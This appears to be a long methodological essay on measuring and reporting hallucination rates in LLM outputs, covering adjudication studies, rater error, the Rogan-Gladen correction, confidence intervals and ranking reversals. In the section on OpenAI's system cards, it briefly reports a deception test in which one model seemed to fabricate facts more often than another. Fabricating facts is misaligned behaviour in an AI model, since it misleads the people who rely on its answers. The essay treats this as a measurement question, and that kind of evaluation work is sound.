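If the adjudicators accept every correct flag (a = 1), they would uphold 85% of flags if 85% were correct and they rejected all the wrong ones, if 70% were correct and they accepted half of the wrong ones, or if 50% were correct and they accepted 70% of the wrong ones. In the controlled fact-checking experiments, people accepted many wrong verdicts that came with reasons, so b, the share of wrong flags accepted, could be well above zero.

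The adjudicators rejected nearly all lone clearances, but this result is no more decisive. A model that flagged a summary gave them a few words to check, while a model that passed one gave a reason but no span. A clearance also takes longer to confirm than a flag, because every claim has to be verified. The two-to-one vote against a lone clearance might also have counted against it, though the adjudicators usually upheld lone flags, which were outvoted by the same margin.

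Adjudicators upheld only a third of the benchmark's hallucination flags that had no model explanation. These flags are the closest available comparison group, but neither model had flagged the same summaries, so they may have been weaker cases. On SummEval, the benchmark counts a summary as hallucinated if even one expert gives it a score of 4.

Some labels may also have changed because the definition of a hallucination changed. The SummEval experts were looking for untrue information, so they could accept true information that wasn't in the source, which the models' prompt counted as a hallucination. An adjudicator who sided with the models in such a case would be changing the definition, even though the experts hadn't missed an error and the models hadn't misled the adjudicator. Since the adjudicators used their own definitions, we can't tell how often this happened.

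To separate these explanations, someone would have to judge the same conflicts without seeing the models' output, and nobody in this study did.

### The new rate and the new scores

The adjudicators changed 22 QAGS-C labels, 16 to "hallucinated" and 6 to "sound", which raised the hallucination rate from 51.9% to 56.2%. On SummEval, they changed 56 labels to "hallucinated" and 22 to "sound", which raised the published rate from 18.4% to 20.5%. They reviewed only 100 of the 242 SummEval conflicts, and the 20.5% rate keeps the old labels for the other 142. If the remaining labels changed in the same proportions, the rate would be about 23.5%, but this is a rough estimate because the team took the first 100 conflicts rather than a random sample.

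The models' scores rose too. On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy went from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. For SummEval, Atasoy and colleagues give estimates of 91.0% for GPT-5 Mini and 90.7% for Gemini, which they describe as extended to the unreviewed conflicts. These estimates don't match their own counts. GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the adjudicators on 35 of the 100 reviewed conflicts and Gemini on 18. Extending those shares to all 242 conflicts gives about 94.7% for GPT-5 Mini and 97.3% for Gemini, which reverses the published ranking.

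Gemini gained more because it flagged more. It raised 31 of the 34 lone flags, and the adjudicators upheld 26 of them. The gain is legitimate if those flags were right, but if the adjudicators were too easily persuaded, the procedure favored Gemini for its low threshold.

Both models also count as correct on every undisputed summary. About 1,160 SummEval summaries had three "sound" labels. If 5% of these contain a hallucination that everyone missed, the true rate would be 3.6 points higher, which is more than the published rise of 2.1 points. Both models' scores would also be 3.6 points too high.

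### Adjudicators who saw no labels

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues did a similar re-check in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, but hid the models' verdicts from the people who settled the conflicts. They took 160 outputs from each of four datasets. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 labelled each output under four prompts, answering with a single digit, and the team averaged the answer probabilities. This produced a verdict and a confidence level, but no explanation.

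Two of the paper's authors then labelled the outputs on which this verdict conflicted with the benchmark. They saw the outputs in random order, without the benchmark's label or the models' labels. They presumably knew that most cases were disputed, but not which side had flagged them. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Conflicts (of 160) | Adjudicators sided with the models | Share |
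|---|---|---|---|
| BBC summaries (Maynez and colleagues) | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| Dialogue replies | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| Claims checked against Wikipedia | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| **All** | **182** | **84** | **46%** |

Some benchmark errors are obvious. One source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the benchmark labeled the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" as "inconsistent". In another source, police stopped a boy who was driving a tractor as a taxi for his friends. The summary described him as "driving a taxi on a night taxi", and the benchmark labeled it consistent.

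These adjudicators sided with the models 46% of the time. Atasoy's adjudicators, who could read the explanations, did so in 70 of the 84 cases (83%) where both models agreed against the benchmark. The datasets also differed and Atasoy's models were newer, so the explanations may not account for the difference. When the older models were more than 95% sure of a conflicting verdict, the benchmark was wrong more often, over two thirds of the time.

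The labels also moved in opposite directions in the two studies. About 58% of the labels that Nahum and colleagues corrected became "sound", so the hallucination rate in their sample fell by about two points. In the study with explanations, 72 of 100 changed labels became "hallucinated". The original labels explain at least part of this difference. Nearly 90% of the BBC summaries were first labelled "hallucinated", so most of the mistakes to correct were false alarms.

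Even without model explanations, people tended to switch to flagging once someone had pointed out a problem. Nahum's two adjudicators began with a kappa of 0.49 and reached 0.85 after discussing their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69% went from "sound" to "hallucinated", typically because one adjudicator had found an inconsistency that the other had missed. Atasoy's adjudicators might therefore have favoured specific flags whoever had raised them. That makes the missed-errors explanation more plausible, because a mismatch is easy to confirm once someone has found it, although a colleague can also be persuasive but wrong.

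Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the nine models that Nahum and colleagues tested. GPT-4 moved from third place to first as its accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a small model that was trained on the original labels and had probably picked up some of their errors, fell from second to eighth. But GPT-4 was used to help choose which labels people reviewed, so any mistake it shared with the benchmark was likely to go uncorrected. GPT-4o wasn't used in the selection, and its accuracy rose nearly as much, from 74% to 83%, though it may make many of the same mistakes as GPT-4.

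#### Crowd workers who flagged too little

The same paper has some evidence that not all raters flag everything that looks suspicious. Three crowd workers labelled each of 400 outputs from the four datasets, under instructions that counted any unsupported information as an inconsistency. By majority vote, they judged 76% of the outputs consistent, whereas only about 37% of the outputs in these datasets were consistent under the original labels. Of the outputs that all three workers judged consistent, 38% were hallucinated under both the original and the corrected labels.

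Careless reading probably explains much of this. Kappa among the workers was only 0.07, and Nahum and colleagues had already rejected nearly half of the submitted work for faults such as copied explanations. The result shows that human labels can be far too lenient, but not that careful raters have high thresholds.

### Filtering a model's suggestions

A model can also suggest errors while a team is still building a benchmark. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, started with summaries whose errors other people had already described. They asked an LLM to list as many further errors as it could find, then reviewed its suggestions themselves and discarded the false ones. The number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries previously considered error-free, 128 turned out to contain an error.

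The reviewers removed 181 summaries because they could not decide whether some suggestions were errors. The published totals imply that 88 of these came from the 500 "sound" summaries. The hallucination rate among the 500 is therefore 26% if the undecided summaries count as sound, 31% if left out, and 43% if they count as hallucinated.

Two people reviewed 150 of the examples and agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.73, which is good agreement for hallucination labels. But both saw the model's suggestions, so they could both have accepted a convincing false one, which would have raised kappa.

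Reviewers have many false suggestions to catch. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four LLMs on the finished benchmark, using prompts that made the models reason step by step, between 32% and 41% of the errors the models reported were not errors. The models often failed to make a simple deduction from the source, or flagged omissions although the prompt told them to check only what the summary contained. They also flagged harmless rewording.

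If Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong nearly as often, adjudicators who upheld 85% of lone flags must have accepted some incorrect ones. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is a newer model and the 32% to 41% range is for individual errors rather than whole summaries.

The models most often failed to report true information that the source didn't contain. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues replaced some of these additions with similar but false ones, such as a different city, the model caught 88% of the replacements. It had apparently passed the originals because they matched its background knowledge. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini might both pass "completed in 1889" for the same reason, and so might an expert looking for untrue information. The summary would then have three "sound" labels and would never reach an adjudicator, even though the year breaks the rule in the models'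 prompt.

### Doctors and fact-checkers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) recorded what adjudicators thought before and after reading comments from other people and a model. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and split them into sections at the line breaks. Twenty first-pass raters marked sections that contained errors. The raters were a mix of AI researchers, medical professionals and students training for medical professions.

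Agreement between the raters was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15. At least two raters judged each of 1,741 sections that made a claim. They unanimously flagged 6 of these and disagreed about 402, so the error rate was 0.3% if every rater had to flag a section and 23% if one flag was enough.

At least one general practitioner and one professional-standard fact-checker, recruited through Prolific, reviewed each section. The doctors found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. GPT-5 then judged the sections and gave a short reason for each verdict. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudication, nearly all because the raters disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

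If all the undisputed "sound" sections really are sound, roughly 32% of sections with claims contain an error according to the doctors and 28% according to the fact-checkers. Neither figure estimates the error rate of ordinary chatbots, because about a quarter of the answers came from a prompt designed to insert an error. Measured against the adjudicated labels, a single first-pass rater caught only about one error in five.

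The choice of reference labels changed GPT-5's score even more. Cecil and Freedman found that only 2% of its flags were correct against the first-pass raters' unanimous labels, but 90% were correct against the adjudicated labels. The 90% is somewhat inflated because GPT-5's flags had helped decide what the adjudicators saw. Fresh runs of the same model, whose new flags nobody had adjudicated, scored 81% to 82%.

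Some of the "missed" errors reflect a difference in instructions. First-pass raters were told to expect many or most sections to be accurate and that they didn't have to check references. The doctors' instructions listed incorrect or non-existent publications as examples of minor errors. A doctor could therefore find an error, such as an invented journal article, in a section that a first-pass rater had correctly judged sound under the first-pass guidelines.

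#### Before and after the comments

Each doctor first judged a section from their own knowledge and then read the comments from first-pass raters and GPT-5. In 65% of these judgements the doctor found an error straight away, including major errors in 35%. In another 12% they said they would need to do research, and in 22% they found nothing wrong. After reading the comments, the doctors reported errors in a further 20%, bringing the total to about 85%. The share with major errors rose from 35% to about 44%.

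The 20-point rise is not a fair measure of persuasion. The second question began "Assuming the comments are correct", so a doctor could report an error without being convinced there was one. Only doctors who hadn't yet reported an error had to answer it, so the comments could add error reports, with no equivalent way to remove them. Doctors could go back and change their first answers, so the comments may also have influenced some of the 65%.

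Even so, the 65% is decent evidence that the first-pass raters missed real errors. The doctors knew that earlier reviewers had "noticed issues", which may have lowered their thresholds, but the question didn't describe those issues.

In one case the comment clearly helped. A chatbot had listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. The doctor passed this at first, but then read GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and doesn't usually cause greasy stools. The doctor agreed and gave an anatomical reason. In another case, GPT-5 flagged several statements, including a claim that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200% to 300% of the usual calories. The doctor and the fact-checker both recorded a major error, so a dataset that kept only their labels would show perfect agreement. But they differed on the calorie claim. The fact-checker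 had found hospital guidance that many teenagers with the disease need 30% to 50% more calories than others, while the doctor thought that many children do need two or three times the usual amount.

#### Disagreement between adjudicators

Two doctors reviewed the same section in 114 cases and agreed on 81% of them, but alpha was only 0.05 because they flagged almost everything. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections. One answer said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker couldn't find this on major hospitals' websites and counted it as a fabrication, while a doctor accepted it as a possible complication for some people. More votes wouldn't settle this without a rule, as in the dispute over "cigarette".

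Cecil and Freedman also tried their method on MedExpert, an existing set of expert-labelled answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the original experts had passed, and new doctors found errors in 51 of them (78%). GPT-5 passed another 59 that the experts had flagged, and the doctors found errors in only 32 of those (54%). The original experts seem to have missed some errors and flagged some correct sections. Some of the disagreement again comes from different labelling rules, because MedExpert focused on potential harm to patients and the new doctors counted errors too minor to matter, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis.

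### An experiment that could separate the explanations

SummEval would be a good place to test whether explanations reveal errors or merely persuade people, since the articles are short and the conflicts are already known. A team would first write one rule, including what to do about true additions. It would then mix four kinds of summary in random order, without telling raters which is which:

- all 242 conflicts;
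- a random sample of undisputed summaries, some flagged by everyone and some passed by everyone;
- control summaries that are definitely sound, each with a false flag that a model really produced;
- control summaries that definitely contain a hallucination, each with a correct flag.

Raters who had never seen the dataset would be randomly assigned to one of these displays.

| Display | What raters see besides the article and summary |
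|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing |
| Case for flagging | A reason and the suspect words |
| Case for passing | A reason and the supporting passage from the article |
| Both cases | Both of the above, in random order |

Comparing blind raters with those who see the case for flagging would not be enough. If blind raters flag fewer summaries, they may have escaped a misleading argument, or they may have overlooked a real error that the argument would have shown them. The controls can tell these apart, because they measure how often raters accept right flags (a) and wrong ones (b). The earlier equation then gives the share of the models' flags that are right:

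g = (share upheld − b) / (a − b)

Suppose raters uphold 85% of the disputed flags and accept 95% of the correct control flags. If they also accept 40% of the false control flags, about 82% of the disputed flags are right. If they accept 70% of the false control flags, only 60% of the disputed flags are right, and a good part of the rise in the hallucination rate comes from persuasion. The false control flags need to be ones that models produced, since an argument written for the test might be much easier or harder to resist.

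The case for passing a summary should include a quoted passage, so that raters can check either verdict. If showing raters the case for passing lowers the share of flagged summaries about as much as showing them the case for flagging raises it, they are probably following whichever argument they read. The explanations are working as intended if the case for passing helps raters dismiss false flags but rarely leads them to pass real hallucinations.

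The experiment would need only about 50 disputed flags per display, each judged by a different rater, to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between upholding 85% and upholding 60%. SummEval probably has about 65 flags raised by only one model, which would be enough because different raters could judge the same flags under each display. If raters also checked 200 undisputed summaries, each with three "sound" labels, and found no hallucinations, the true share of such summaries with hallucinations would probably be below 1.5%, and the measured overall rate could be too low by about one point at most.

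A team that can't recruit separate groups could have the same adjudicators label each summary before and after seeing the arguments for both verdicts. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given, so this design would probably understate how much explanations can sway them.

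## Estimating and reporting a hallucination rate

Raters still make mistakes after a team has settled its disputed cases, and those mistakes distort the published rate. A team that knows its raters' hit and false-alarm rates can correct the total without finding out which labels are wrong. Rearranging the earlier equation for the measured rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

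Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, and it works the same way for human raters.

Suppose raters with a hit rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 15.9% label 22.7% of outputs as hallucinated. They would have labeled 15.9% that way if no output were hallucinated and 84.1% if every output were. Their 22.7% is 6.8 points above the bottom of that 68.2-point range, so the estimated true rate is 6.8/68.2, or 10%.

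The correction can also reconcile Ines's and Tom's measured rates, which were 27% and 12.4%. On the control cases, Ines flagged 90% of the hallucinated outputs and 20% of the sound ones, and Tom flagged 70% and 6%. The formula gives (27 − 20) / 70 for Ines and (12.4 − 6) / 64 for Tom, so both corrected rates are 10%.

This correction doesn't determine what counts as a hallucination, because the hit and false-alarm rates depend on how someone labelled the controls. Ines's flags on additions like "completed in 1889" are false alarms, which the formula removes, if such additions are labelled sound in the controls, but hits if they are labelled hallucinations. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a fixed way of resolving disagreements, and then treat the human label as the truth. An LLM judge corrected against Ines's ordinary labels would therefore give a rate of about 27%,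 compared with about 12% if it were corrected against Tom's.

### Why false alarms matter most when hallucinations are rare

If the team estimates the false-alarm rate at 13% when it is 15.9%, the estimated hallucination rate rises from 10% to 13.6%. Underestimating the hit rate by the same amount would raise it only to 10.4%, because 90% of the outputs contain no hallucinations.

The problem gets worse as models improve. In this table, the raters stay the same and only the model changes. The last column shows the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated, calculated with a standard formula that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for diagnostic tests.

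| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.7% | 37% |
| 5% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 1% | 16.6% | 5% |
| 0% | 15.9% | 0% |

If a developer cut the true hallucination rate from 5% to 1%, a reduction of four fifths, the measured rate would fall by less than three percentage points.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case with the same difficulty. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected women. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only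 32 uninfected women in the validation study.

### Controls that can support the correction

Seeded controls are usually easier to label than real outputs. A rater who raises false alarms on 13% of easy sound controls might do so on 15.9% of ordinary sound outputs, and the corrected rate would be 13.6% instead of 10%. The team can estimate error rates better by having a more careful panel relabel a random sample of ordinary outputs without seeing the first labels. The sample has to include outputs that nobody flagged, or the team can't estimate how many hallucinations the raters missed.

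The people who label the controls shouldn't see a model's verdict either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested an LLM judge that checked whether recommended products exist in a shop's catalogue, and acknowledges that the form the human raters filled in showed the judge's verdict. This probably made the judge look more accurate than it was.

The same study had too few controls for a film catalogue. One of the judge's two error rates rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The researchers sensibly kept the raw rates as their main result. A negative estimate means that the measured rate and the assumed error rates can't all be right, though with small samples the mismatch may be due to chance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaced negative estimates with zero. This avoids an impossible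 figure, but readers should still be told about the replacement.

The error rates also have to use the same unit as the measured rate. If catches are independent, a rater who catches 70% of hallucinated claims will flag 91% of responses that contain two of them, so using the hit rate for claims to correct a rate for responses would overcorrect it. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on an LLM judge that monitors customer-service transactions, acknowledges such a mismatch and offers its corrected figures only as rough illustrations.

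That judge caught about a fifth of the problem patterns that people had found, and in one batch it reported no problems. According to the paper, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. If such data showed that a judge catches 20% of hallucinations, and that held for the current batch, finding none in 300 outputs would suggest a true rate below about 5%. But a catch rate measured on an earlier batch may not apply to a new one, especially if the remaining errors are subtler.

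### Reporting uncertainty

A published rate often comes with a margin of error that reflects only the number of outputs. For 1,000 outputs and a measured rate of 22.7%, the usual 95% interval runs from 20% to 25%. If the true rate is 10%, that interval is precise and wrong. The interval for the corrected rate also has to include uncertainty about the hit and false-alarm rates:

variance = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/s + π² h(1 − h)/k] / (h − f)²

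Here π is the corrected rate, m the measured rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The sample has n ordinary outputs, s sound controls and k hallucinated controls. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. These are the results for the running example, with negative limits set to zero.

| Controls | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
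| 50 sound, 50 hallucinated | 0% to 24% |
| 100 sound, 100 hallucinated | 0% to 20% |
| 180 sound, 20 hallucinated | 2% to 18% |
| 900 sound, 100 hallucinated | 5% to 15% |
| Error rates known exactly | 6% to 14% |

The second and third rows use the same number of controls, but the third gives a narrower interval because most of its controls measure the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, about ten cases of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the controls. In one of their examples, about 200 controls produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The corrected accuracy in that example is exactly zero and the interval can't extend below it, so most teams will need more controls to get an interval that narrow.

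These intervals are approximate, particularly with few controls. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly because it relies on a normal curve, and that most of the alternatives it tests treat the error rates as known. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) object to treating the rates as known because researchers always estimate them from data. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary cases to each count, which helps when a sample has very few errors.

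Another way to get an interval is to simulate repeating the study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* has a good example, in which an LLM decided whether pairs of reviewers' comments on a scientific paper made similar points. The researchers repeated these steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measured rate.
2. Draw new hit and false-alarm rates that are compatible with the validation data.
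3. Apply the correction.

The middle 95% of the results form the interval. They drew whole papers because comments on the same paper aren't independent. A hallucination study with several summaries of each article should draw whole articles for the same reason.

#### Differences between raters

Labelling more outputs doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only a few raters. If Ines and Tom each labelled 1,000 outputs, their intervals would be about 24% to 30% and 10% to 14%. Someone who saw only one interval would confidently rule out the other rater's rate.

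A team with a dozen or more raters can draw both raters and articles at random in the simulation. If it has only two or three raters, no calculation can show how much other raters would differ, so it is better to publish the rate from each rater's labels.

#### Different thresholds

A threshold is partly a choice, so it makes little sense to include it in a margin of error. The team can instead report the rate under several rules. In this invented example, raters graded 1,000 outputs from each of three models according to the worst problem in each output. The strict rule has the highest threshold for flagging an output, so it gives the lowest rate. The brackets show only sampling uncertainty.

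| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: contradicted content only | 4% (3–5) | 8% (6–10) | 2% (1–3) |
| Middle: also unsupported content, unless it is true | 10% (8–12) | 13% (11–15) | 6% (5–8) |
| Lenient: any content the source doesn't support | 25% (22–28) | 16% (14–18) | 11% (9–13) |

Reporting only 10% for Model A would leave out the range from 4% to 25%, which is much wider than any of the sampling intervals.

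### When a ranking survives

Model C has the lowest rate under every rule in the table, so it ranks first whichever of them is used. Models A and B change places because A contradicts its source less often but adds many more true facts. To check whether a ranking depends on the cut-off, a team can keep a running total for each model, starting with the most serious grade and adding milder grades one at a time. If one model's total is lower at every step, it ranks ahead at any cut-off on that scale.

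A change in how readily raters flag is less dangerous, provided that they make errors at the same rates on both models. In that case

measured gap = true gap × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

so the gap shrinks but keeps its direction. With the raters from the running example, true rates of 10% and 5% become 22.7% and 19.3%. The better model still leads, though the team needs a larger sample to be sure.

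The ranking of two models can reverse if raters raise more false alarms on one than on the other. Suppose the first model hallucinates in 10% of outputs and the second in 15%, and raters catch 84% of hallucinations from both. Because the first model writes in an odd style, raters wrongly flag 16% of its hallucination-free outputs, compared with 5% of the second model's. The measured rates are 22.8% and 16.9%, so the better model looks worse. Correcting both measured rates with the same average rater error rates would keep the wrong order.

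Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal of this kind with LLM judges. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models increased Gemma's estimated deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49.

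The correction made things worse because it divides by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, a quantity called Youden's J. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, and a J near zero means the judge can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from the rate in a human-labelled sample of each model's answers and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on all the answers differ from its verdicts on the sample. The adjustment gets little weight when the judge is poor. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost tied, the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind even though J showed no clear difference between the models. Lee and colleagues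 defend reusing error rates when a judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. That is a strong assumption for hallucination labels, because Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers reported fewer errors in assertive text, although the researchers themselves found more.

The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with GPT-5, shows these rates for answers to typical ChatGPT prompts.

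| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two GPT-5 models lead on both measures. OpenAI o3 is slightly better than GPT-4o by claims and slightly worse by responses, perhaps because it makes more claims in each response. The response measure also counts only major errors, which could contribute to the change in ranking, and the gaps are small enough that chance could explain them.

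### How OpenAI checked its automated grader

An LLM grader with web access produced those figures, and OpenAI checked its judgments against people's. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people independently judged whether the claims the grader had extracted from the responses were correct, and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans", which it took as a reason to trust the grader.

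That may be right, since people do miss errors, but the card leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it. OpenAI doesn't report who checked the claims, how many they checked, how long they could search, how many disagreements went each way or whether the inspectors could see the grader's reasons. People also judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so the check can't reveal errors in anything the grader skipped.

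An agreement rate of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims people and the grader flagged. If each flagged half of the claims, kappa would be 0.5, but if each flagged a fifth, it would be about 0.22. The sample probably had more errors than ordinary traffic. If the grader had flagged 13% of the claims, as it did for GPT-4o, people would have had to flag at least 12% for the two to disagree on a quarter of the claims, and at 12% the two would have flagged almost entirely different claims. A sample with many errors can still be used to estimate a hit rate, but OpenAI published neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the company can correct the figures in the chart.

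OpenAI's 2026 documents describe no new human check in their sections on hallucinations. They do give more detail about which prompts it used and what it counted. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the prompts came from conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. (If more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct, the first figure can't be literally true, so it may mean 23% fewer errors.)

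OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports two measures for the same kind of prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5, but it was significantly less likely to repeat the specific error a user had reported. A writer could honestly use either result as a headline. For the August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) uses three sets of prompts: ones heavy in factual claims, ones from user reports, and difficult medical, legal and financial ones. Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than that of the model it replaced on all three. OpenAI warns that these prompts are deliberately hard and that the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

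The cards also include an example of false alarms that may differ between models. In a separate test for deception, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations had caused false positives, possibly more for one model than the other. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI adds that fabricated facts are very rare and that the judge for this category has lower precision, meaning that fewer of its flags are right. Some loss of precision is expected when the behavior being judged is rare.

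### What a reader needs to know

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The rule, including what happens to true additions and hedged guesses | The same labels can give quite different rates under different rules |
| How the team chose the outputs | Rates on hard prompts don't apply to ordinary use |
| The unit, and how many claims a typical response makes | Longer responses have more chances to contain an error |
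| How many raters judged each output, and the vote rule | In the earlier example with three raters, the vote rule moved the rate from 3.5% to 34.1% |
| What raters could see | A visible verdict can raise agreement without making labels more accurate |
| Hit and false-alarm rates for each model, with the number of controls | Readers can't correct the rate or trust a close ranking without them |
| What happened to refusals and undecided cases | Leaving them out changes the total |

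Fiedler's checklist for LLM judges overlaps with this one. He also asks researchers to state whether a rate is raw or corrected and which sources of random variation its interval covers, and to make weaker claims if the judge performs poorly.

Researchers can already report much of this on a standard online form, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (HEDS), by Shimorina and Belz (2021). It comes with guidance on filling it in and scripts that convert the answers into a document. Each datasheet covers one experiment, which may measure several qualities but must compare one set of systems under one design. A team that ran one evaluation on whole summaries and another on marked spans would presumably fill in two datasheets.

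*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of the datasheet's questions and says that researchers can answer most of them before the study begins. The questions include how the researchers select outputs, how much statistical power the sample has, who the evaluators are, what training they get, what they see while judging and how the researchers process their answers. Answering early is especially useful for hallucination rates, because a team that has already written down its vote rule and how it treats true additions can't choose them later to favour its own model.

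HEDS is meant for human evaluations of every kind, so it doesn't cover everything that should be reported with a hallucination rate. None of the 20 questions is about the raters' hit and false-alarm rates or about results under a second threshold. The closest is "What quality assurance measures are used?", but a team could answer it by describing an attention check, which doesn't measure a rater's threshold.
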